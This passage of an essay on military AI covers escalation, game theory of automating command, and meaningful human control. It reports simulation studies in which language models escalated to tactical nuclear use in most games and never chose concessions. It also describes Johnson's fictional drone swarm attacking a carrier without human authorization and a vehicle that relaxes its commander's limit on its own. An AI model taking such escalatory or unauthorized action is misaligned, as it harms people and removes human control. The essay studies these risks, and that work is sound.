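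Russia has reportedly introduced Svod, a system that combines data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, notes that one motive was Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Svod gives those officers a better picture and shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but it does not replace them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and China, have also said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. These states could break their promises, but the promises make it harder to treat full automation as settled.

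Paul Scharre accepts the forecast but draws a different conclusion. In a 2024 article published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, he says he expects military competition to end in war at machine speed and beyond human control, so he wants governments to agree on limits before that happens. Project Ploughshares quotes the engineer Zena Assaad, who blames a "fabricated fear of falling behind" for some of the competitive pressure.

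### Escalation and the "AI commander"

A faster force can win a battle and still leave its country worse off if the battle starts a larger war. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's violence or scope, and it can happen when neither side wants it. One government takes a step it considers limited. The other sees a bigger threat and hits back harder, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. A pause between steps gives leaders a chance to discover the misunderstanding. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy's advisers had time for 43 hours of recorded meetings. Two forces with the 11-second loop from the earlier example could go through five exchanges in under a minute, before a leader on either side had heard of the first.

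James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues in an essay for the European Leadership Network that automating the OODA loop would make AI a strategic actor in its own right. He calls this the "AI commander" problem and illustrates it with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones that has lost contact with its controllers receives a warning about an approaching American carrier group. The drones attack and disable the carrier before anyone in China has considered whether to fight the United States.

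The United States responds with a limited bombing of the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China believes the Americans are trying to disable its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks US bases in Japan and Guam. It also detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii to signal resolve and disable electronics without directly damaging the islands.

Johnson's story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. It does show how a decision that makes sense tactically can be a disaster politically. One might program a drone to attack a threatening ship, but whether to attack this ship was a decision for a head of government. People make the later decisions in the story, however, including the one to use a nuclear weapon, and human leaders can misread each other without a machine being involved. The machine starts the crisis when nobody has chosen to,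 and leaves the leaders less time to recover.

### Why both sides might automate

A government may see this danger and still feel that it has to automate command. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, explains why. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to keep people in command or to automate. Each cell in the table gives the value of the result to A, then to B, with higher numbers being better.

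| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people in command, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping people. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping people. So A does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept people. This prisoner's dilemma is the best version of the speed argument because it explains why sensible governments could automate even if they all regretted it.

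The result depends on the numbers, however, and the table leaves out accidents between two automated forces. Suppose they reduce the value of the last outcome from 2 to 0 for each side:

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps people, A still does better by automating, but if B automates, A now does better by keeping people, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that B automates, A's expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) if it automates and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* if it keeps people. These are equal when *p* is one half, so in this version A should automate only if it thinks B probably won't. This is the opposite of the usual claim that A must automate because B will.

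Even a small chance of an accident can change the game. Suppose a catastrophic war is worth −18 to each side and two automated forces start one by accident with probability *q*. The value to each side when both automate is then 2(1 − *q*) − 18*q*, or 2 − 20*q*. Once *q* passes 5%, this falls below 1 and automating is no longer always best. A 10% chance gives the 0 in the second table.

The situation is still dangerous when the risk of accidents is taken into account. The second table is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government might rush to automate first and announce it, to force its rival to hold back. If the rival does the same, both end up with the worst result. An agreement to keep people in command would be better for both, but each would need to know that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles,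 but they would have much more trouble establishing whether an officer really approves each launch or whether software can bypass the officer in wartime.

Both tables also leave out partial automation. A country that automates its missile defense but keeps people in charge of strikes may be at only a small disadvantage against a fully automated rival. If partial automation raises its payoff from 1 to more than 2, it has no reason to automate fully, even in the first table.

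### Language models in simulated crises

The second table depends on how automated forces would behave toward each other. Researchers cannot observe that in a real crisis, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* summarizes an early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers. They could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. All five showed some initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

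Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that side that this was an accident.

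At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action the models chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Without one, it played cautiously and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. This resembles the danger in the second table.

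Payne acknowledges that his games were artificial. The countries were fictional, and a game could have a winner even after an all-out nuclear war, which may have led the models to treat such a war as one more way to win. Some prompts included a message to the leader that the opportunity might not come again. Accidents happened in 86% of the matches, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a real arsenal. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of GPT-5.2's change. No people played the same games for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

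The largest recent study found far more restraint. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about threats to its survival. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

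Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games, each with many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the studies. One likely cause is that Payne's models faced the consequences of earlier moves, including the opponent's, while the models in the other study answered a single question about a crisis that someone else had described.

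The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may trouble a commander more than the average result. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and the model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

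The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises a country that has fought nine rounds over a fictional resource and must choose its final move. Only the language varies between runs. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, an inconsistency that would be unacceptable in a human adviser.

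Jensen and colleagues' study used a multiple-choice format that left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and it too had no human comparison. Experts might also disagree with one another, or give different answers themselves a week later. None of these studies tested the planning tools from DASH, and nobody in this debate proposes that a language model should decide to start a nuclear war. But Payne's deadline result bears directly on the speed argument, because supporters of automation want to hand decisions to machines when time is short. A model that was cautious in his open-ended games became one of the most dangerous players under a deadline. An army would need to test its own system many times, under a deadline and against another machine, before it could know which of the two tables applied to that system.

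## What meaningful human control requires

People on most sides of the debate want humans to keep control of lethal force, and many call this *meaningful human control*. They disagree about what a person must know, do and be able to stop before the control counts as meaningful. An officer who approves strikes on forty people without reading their files has signed off on every strike but exercised no judgment. A captain may have judged the situation well before switching a warship's gun to automatic to meet incoming missiles.

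### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence note. In the note, the ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It thought that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed what the laws of war require.

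A government could take that step and still claim to have kept its promise, because somebody would have programmed the aircraft and decided where to send it. Article 36 objected that a person sets some limits on every mission, so control must mean more than that. It listed three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects, and they know why a specific object has come up as a target.
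- Action: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Ministers kept using the word loosely. That June, one told the House of Commons that some defensive systems could already run automatically, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

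Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks. One attack may include several objects, such as the trucks in a convoy. But in its view, control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the effects. Many people who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" left out the reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that they might then mean control over the weapon, over its targeting functions or over each attack. An operator may have control over an armed drone, in that they can start, steer and recall it, but not over each attack, because they don't learn which boat it has selected until the boat explodes.

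### An informed decision

Article 36 (2015) said that control must at minimum be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires every shot but controls almost nothing. The opposite extreme is someone who kills an enemy with a sword.

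Most attacks fall somewhere between. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, with only sensors and computers to go on. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. From this and other examples of how armed forces use weapons today, they draw three conditions:

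1. The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about it.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its users, in a way that gives those users effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that real armies could meet. A year earlier the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign against autonomous weapons, had proposed a much stricter one, under which a commander would have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that armies have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that for most of history nobody could call back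 a projectile. Their own conditions allow missiles that nobody can recall after launch, as well as the automatic defenses against missiles, rockets and aircraft that at least 30 countries had by 2015.

The comparison with the catapult weakens the campaigners' case less than it seems to. Nobody can call back a stone, but a stone doesn't choose its target. It makes sense to ask for a way to stop a weapon that chooses its target after launch, even if we never asked for one with stones. And because Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armies use without controversy, we cannot use their method to judge whether anyone should have objected to those weapons.

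The hardest part of their account is deciding how much information an officer needs to establish that a strike will be lawful. A few facts may be enough over an empty stretch of sea. In a town, the officer might need to know who lives on each floor of a building, and might be unable to find out.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) first ask what it takes for people to control their own actions. They borrow an answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in trouble in the street, know they ought to help, and be unable to leave the house. Their decision-making fails to respond to a reason they recognize. A brainwashed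 person may meet the first condition but not the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They use these ideas to set requirements for the weapon and the people around it.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To spell this out they use conditional statements from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the system has to establish whether there are children at a target. It tracks their presence if both of these statements are true:

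- If children were there, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, the system would not register any.

The system must also act on what it registers. If the presence of children is a reason for the commander to hold fire, the weapon must hold fire too.

A good test score does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Suppose snow appears in 95% of the wolf photographs and 5% of the husky photographs. A program that detects only snow would classify 95% of the photographs correctly, but it would label every husky in the snow a wolf. An army that tested its targeting software on one kind of terrain could similarly find that the software misidentifies targets on another.

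*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver is in no state to control the car when it crashes, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. An officer who can no longer influence a weapon in flight may likewise have controlled the attack through an earlier decision.

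Tracing fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, the programmers may know exactly where the software goes wrong but assume that commanders will use it sensibly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software because nobody trained them properly. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even if everyone acted in good faith.

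Commanders would have to learn a great deal before using an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general should consider, including the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how closely people must supervise it, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators know it.

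Unlike Asaro, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to make a decision shortly before each strike. The scholar Mark Roorda argued that an army that follows NATO's targeting procedure can keep control even if no person takes part in the final attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They also accept that a commander may be in control of an atrocity. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon has responded to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and we know whom to prosecute.

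That conclusion is sensible, since we would not say that a murderer had lost control of the gun. But it leaves unclear whose reasons the weapon should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a self-driving car to follow society's traffic rules, not one driver's odd interpretation of them. If a weapon likewise had to respond to the reasons behind the laws of war, the unlawful attack would fail the tracking test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this disagreement, because they hold that people must first settle which reasons are relevant. An engineer designing for control needs that answer first.

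### Limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and supervision

The most practical account comes from a joint project of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI and the Red Cross. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace the problem to the fact that its surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. To compensate, the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that place, and must still exercise judgment over the use of force. They describe three types of measure that can help:

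- Limits on the weapon restrict the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may search, and the size of its effects. They also include fail-safes, such as a weapon that destroys itself or returns when it leaves its area.
- Limits on its surroundings keep civilians away from it. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and soldiers can put up barriers and warning signs.
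- Human supervision lets someone watch what the weapon is doing and veto an attack, take over or switch it off.

Limits on how long a weapon can search matter because the information used to approve the attack goes out of date. Suppose an officer checks a stretch of sea and finds no civilian ships, but civilian ships enter at random, about one every two hours on average. If the weapon searches for ten minutes, the chance that a civilian ship arrives during the search is about 8%. If it searches for six hours, the chance is about 95%, even though the officer was equally careful in both cases.

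Boulanin and colleagues drew on a 2019 workshop that tested measures for human control on fictional scenarios, and concluded that no single combination suits every weapon. Where one type of measure is weak, the others must be stricter. If missiles arrive too fast for anyone to supervise a defensive gun properly, it needs a narrower range of targets and emptier surroundings. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the user has to plan for the weapon to operate unsupervised.

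They are stricter about weapons that attack people. A soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may now be wounded or surrendering, and limiting where and when a weapon operates does not help anyone detect that change. They think these weapons are likely to need human supervision in all circumstances, and perhaps human approval of every attack. An unsupervised weapon might be acceptable against military objects in a few narrow situations.

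### Control as the work of an organization

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof 2019) examines human control in military practice, where an attack is the work of many people. Boulanin and colleagues draw on Ekelhof's research to make the point that control may be spread across everyone who takes part in targeting. When a pilot bombs a planned target, others have usually chosen it, checked that it is lawful and authorized the strike. The accounts above can give the impression that control is a relationship between one person and one weapon. Someone who looked only at what the pilot knew might conclude that an ordinary, careful air strike lacked human control.

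Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends human control back to the design stage. Engineers choose the data a system learns from and decide what its screen shows, including whether the operator can see how uncertain the system is. Commanders decide whether to use it, against which types of target, where and for how long. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have less control than anyone else involved. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes a strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control and overlooks the designers and the planner who approved the weapon for that area.

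If design decisions alone could count as meaningful human control, though, every weapon would qualify, since people designed all of them. Boulanin and colleagues insist that what people do at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. An engineer writing code cannot know that two years later there will be a wedding party at a particular farmhouse. Design affects whether an officer has the means to judge an attack, but someone who knows about the wedding still has to make that judgment.

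### Four weapons compared

The accounts differ most clearly when we apply them to particular weapons, as in the following four cases. In the first, a warship's captain checks the sea around the ship and sets a gun to shoot down incoming missiles by itself for a few minutes, while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. In the second, an officer launches a loitering munition like the Harpy, which nobody can call back after launch, to search an area for enemy radars. In the third, a Ukrainian pilot picks out an enemy vehicle on a drone's camera, jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone, and the drone follows and strikes the vehicle. In the fourth, software at a headquarters lists people to attack, and an officer who sees only a name and a score approves each attack in a few seconds.

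Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept guns like the captain's. Most of the other verdicts in the table are inferences from what each account requires.

| Case | Information, action and accountability (2013) | Informed decision, tested weapon, trained user (2015) | Tracking and tracing (2018) | Limits and supervision (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Passes if the few minutes count as one attack | Passes | Passes if only missiles can set it off | Passes: narrow target, checked sea, off switch |
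| Munition that seeks radars | Doubtful: the officer does not know which radar it will hit | Passes if the officer knows the area and the weapon well enough | Passes only where a matching signal reliably means a lawful target | Passes for a short search with no civilians near; fails for a long one in a town |
| Drone that loses its link | Passes: the pilot chose the vehicle and ordered the attack | Passes, like a missile that nobody can recall | Doubtful: the drone would not notice a surrender | Passes against a vehicle if the pilot planned for jamming; probably fails against a person |
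| List of people for approval | Fails: the officer does not know why each name is there | Fails: the officer is close to the person with the light bulb | Fails if the list responds to phone records and not to what people have done | Fails: it is in effect an autonomous weapon |

The gun has the best record in the table although nobody approves its individual shots, while the list fails every test even with an officer approving each name. Boulanin and colleagues describe systems like the list as possible autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". The assessment of the list would change if the officer could open the intelligence behind each name, had time to read it and could refuse without trouble. Whether officers do this in practice is a separate question.

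The accounts differ on the radar-seeking munition because they differ on whether someone must know the particular object before the attack. Article 36 asks for information about any specific object that comes up as a target, which an officer who has only approved a list of radar signatures cannot have. Horowitz and Scharre accept knowledge of the area and the weapon instead. That knowledge is enough when everything in the area that matches the signature is a lawful target away from civilians, because it then makes no difference which one the munition finds. It is not enough if the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital, since the signal will still match.

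The disagreement over the drone is about what happens after the pilot chooses the vehicle. The machine did not select the target in the ordinary sense, but the crew may then climb out with their hands up, or a bus may pull alongside. The drone would fail the robot arms control committee's 2014 standard, because nobody can call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre would treat it like any other missile in flight. Much depends on how long the drone flies alone. Little time is left for anything to change in three seconds, but in five minutes the vehicle could reach a crowded market. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has chosen anything and the drone then picks a vehicle itself, the case is closer to that of the radar-seeking munition, but harder, because civilians also drive vehicles.

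### Judgment, command and mindfulness

Several people share the concern behind meaningful human control but prefer a different term. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the necessary level open. The directive setting out this policy also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training, as Horowitz and Scharre note. An officer could exercise judgment by deciding carefully, before launch, that a weapon suits the mission, whereas "control" more naturally suggests that the officer can still intervene after launch.

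The gap between meaningful human control and the American standard of human judgment may be small in practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) compares several such phrases and concludes that the disputes are "mostly confined to the margins". A writer of early briefing papers on meaningful human control points out, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the concept never required physical control of the weapon. On that view, human control includes all the structures people create to manage war, which is close to what the Americans mean by judgment.

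In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a more serious departure from meaningful human control. They argue that control assumes close supervision, which needs a steady radio link and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. They would have officers treat machines more like junior commanders. The officer would state the mission's purpose, the desired result and the limits, and the machine would work out how to achieve that result.

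One example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier out of a battle. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and wants to be notified if a detour will add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves after learning of the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

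Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate shows. That is sensible for an ambulance, where exceeding the limit risks a delay. If the machine were a weapon, relaxing a limit might mean striking outside the area the officer had checked, and approval afterward would not help the people there. Armies let junior officers interpret their orders partly because they share training and values and can face punishment. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust in such relationships does not carry over to machines. A commander could delegate to a weapon within limits it can never relax, but Boulanin and colleagues already propose something very similar.

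Holland Michel keeps the word "control" and wants to replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice may be affecting a decision. The software can encourage this, for example by blocking an approval until the user has checked another source for civilians near the target. After a wrongful strike, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. Holland Michel mentions a similar proposal from Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who prefers "meaningful human deliberation".

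The mindfulness test clearly identifies what is wrong with approving forty names at a glance. It suits the ship's gun less well, since Holland Michel writes that "It is impossible to rush a mindful act", and an incoming missile leaves little time to respond. One could instead apply the test to the captain's decision to switch the gun on. But an attentive officer who has bad intelligence or no means of refusing still lacks control, so mindfulness works better as an addition to the other conditions than as a replacement. Holland Michel allows for this by suggesting that mindfulness could serve as a yardstick for "meaningful human control" if it is too late to change the phrase.

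### The charge of vagueness

Because there are so many accounts of meaningful human control, a government can endorse the phrase and then choose whichever account its weapons already satisfy. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle questions it leaves open. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, observes that the concept has wide support but no agreed meaning. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing what people should do.

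Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" knew that it was incomplete. Article 36 itself calls it a "placeholder" in *Evaluating human control*. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see a "constructive ambiguity" in it, because it lets diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They still want to define it more precisely.

A better reply is that law often works with open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, though no statute lists every careless act. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adds that several areas of law already use control as a test, for instance to decide who is liable for harm. In the laws of war, the proportionality rule forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and, as Article 36 noted in 2013, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive.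 The objection that meaningful human control is vague would apply equally to proportionality.

But open standards become clearer mainly when someone applies them to cases. Courts have heard so many claims about careless driving that drivers have a fair idea of what the law expects. Very few targeting decisions reach a judge, and armed forces keep most of the details secret. Governments would therefore interpret the standard themselves, with little to correct them.

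Crootof proposes keeping the standard flexible within limits. States may argue about what control requires, but they may not interpret it in a way that conflicts with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, or that weakens the protection these rules already give. Suppose an army can destroy a bridge either with a crude bomb that a pilot releases by hand or with an accurate autonomous weapon that would spare the houses nearby. If the army chose the bomb because the pilot had more control over it, it would be using the standard to justify killing people whom existing law requires it to spare.

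The minimum standard rules out the worst interpretations of meaningful human control but doesn't say how much control is enough. A treaty or national policy could leave that open and still require definite answers about each weapon: what it may attack, where and for how long it may search, what the user must know beforehand, and who can stop it. The captain of the warship could answer these questions in a few sentences, but the officer with the forty names couldn't explain why any of them was on the list.

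## The argument for human control as a principled position

Human control can look like a mere compromise because it lies between rejecting military AI outright and automating command, and because governments that agree on little else can endorse it. If a buyer offers $100 for a carpet and the seller wants $200, they may settle on $150, though nothing about the carpet makes that the right price. Human control would be the same kind of compromise if the only argument for it were that both sides can accept it.

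They can say more. Different writers defend claims that together make an argument:

1. A killing in war must rest on the judgment of someone who grasps the reasons for it and can answer for it.
2. That judgment can cover a class of targets limited in kind, place and time. Nobody has to make it again for each shot.
3. An army can use AI within such a judgment.
4. So an army may use some lethal AI, but it may not let AI take over the judgment.

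Insisting on human judgment rules out command automation, but it does not require rejecting AI weapons. A pacifist could still reject them for other reasons.

### Someone who grasps the reasons

Miller argues that AI systems cannot recognize moral properties such as innocence or mercy, so engineers have to give them non-moral stand-ins. In his example, a machine may shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light-blue uniforms that are not close to other bipeds. Under this rule, the machine might correctly target enemy soldiers for months, and then target one who is holding out his rifle to surrender it. Engineers could add a rule about surrender, but they would need a stand-in for that too. Miller adds that war, unlike chess, has no precise and settled rules to program. Whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle.

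In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles that people must keep. Someone has to catch the failures that technical safeguards miss, someone has to be liable to criminal charges, and a moral agent has to make the decisions about people's lives. Better engineering might one day make the first role unnecessary, but not the other two.

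One person can make the judgment and another can fire. Miller imagines an analyst who studies drone video and determines that a man is planting a bomb, and an operator who fires on the basis of that finding. They share the aim that the man should die only if he really is planting a bomb. Armies have long divided up killing in this way, and the argument is consistent with the practice, though it rules out any killing for which nobody, at any stage, understood the reasons.

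### How much one judgment can cover

If the argument required someone to judge every shot, it would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. Wood (2026) calls such a requirement a "ban in disguise" and notes that it would also forbid missile defenses that hardly anyone objects to. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood thinks the owner was in control throughout but forgot about the colleague.

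Wood's military example is a weapon that detects tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from heavy farm machinery. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farmland or use it only at night. Suppose 40 tanks and 10 combine harvesters move around a district by day, and only the tanks move at night. One in five of the vehicles it identifies as tanks would be a harvester by day, and none would be at night, even though the weapon is the same.

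Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, considers a man in enemy uniform who approaches a base from enemy territory with a rocket launcher. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between an operator who decides to attack him and one who tells a defense system to attack anyone meeting the same conditions. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) argues that people define a weapon's decision processes when they write its software. That is less true of software that learns from examples.

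An operator looking at one man can notice something that nobody thought to include in the conditions for attack, such as a white cloth tied to his launcher. A judgment about a class of targets is good enough only if the reasons for attacking apply to everything likely to fit the description at that place and time. This is easier to establish when the targets are missiles than when they are people.

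Amoroso and Tamburrini set much tighter limits than Wood. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, because a person chose the line. They object, with some hesitation, to letting Britain's Brimstone missile search a "kill box" and hit whatever fits its target description, because the missile then seems to choose the target. An early Brimstone that worked only this way did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select the target with a laser.

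### AI that takes over the judgment

In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) want AI to complement rather than replace human judgment. Miller would accept some AI weapons if a person must approve each attack or can stop it. But software that doesn't fire weapons can also replace a person's judgment.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a commander who tells an AI agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent, built on a language model, decides which sensors to use, which to rely on and when it has enough evidence. In another of her examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks. The agent infers that the mismatch is significant.

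The agent has already done the interpreting by the time the commander sees the result. Davidovic concludes that human judgment has little effect in the parts of an operation where such agents work, and that armies cannot justify using some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them.

Human intelligence officers also interpret reports before a commander reads them, but they can understand why it matters which truck holds the hostage, and they can be held responsible for a careless guess. The commander could let the agent gather the evidence and have a person draw the conclusion, though this would lose much of the agent's speed. So the claim that an army can use AI within a human judgment is true of only some systems, and it can be false even of one that never fires a weapon.

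### Until machines are reliable, or for good

Heyns (2017) separates two questions about autonomous weapons: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" Supporters of human control may worry about either. The *conditional* version of their position requires people to stay in control until machines are reliable enough, while the *standing* version requires this even after that.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes a conditional case for human control. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic is "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons".

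M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that we would have an obligation to use autonomous targeting if it ever proved superior to people against moving and unexpected targets. She would require proof that a weapon does significantly better than people in similar circumstances. She also thinks the most meaningful form of control is deciding beforehand what to attack and under what conditions.

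Cummings leaves the choice of what to attack to people, but it is hard to see why the conditional version of the argument for human control should stop there. If people should approve strikes only because machines are unreliable, then presumably they should choose what to attack only for the same reason, and a machine that chose better should take over that decision too. The conditional version would eventually lead to command automation, and anyone who wants to avoid this needs a reason that does not depend on reliability.

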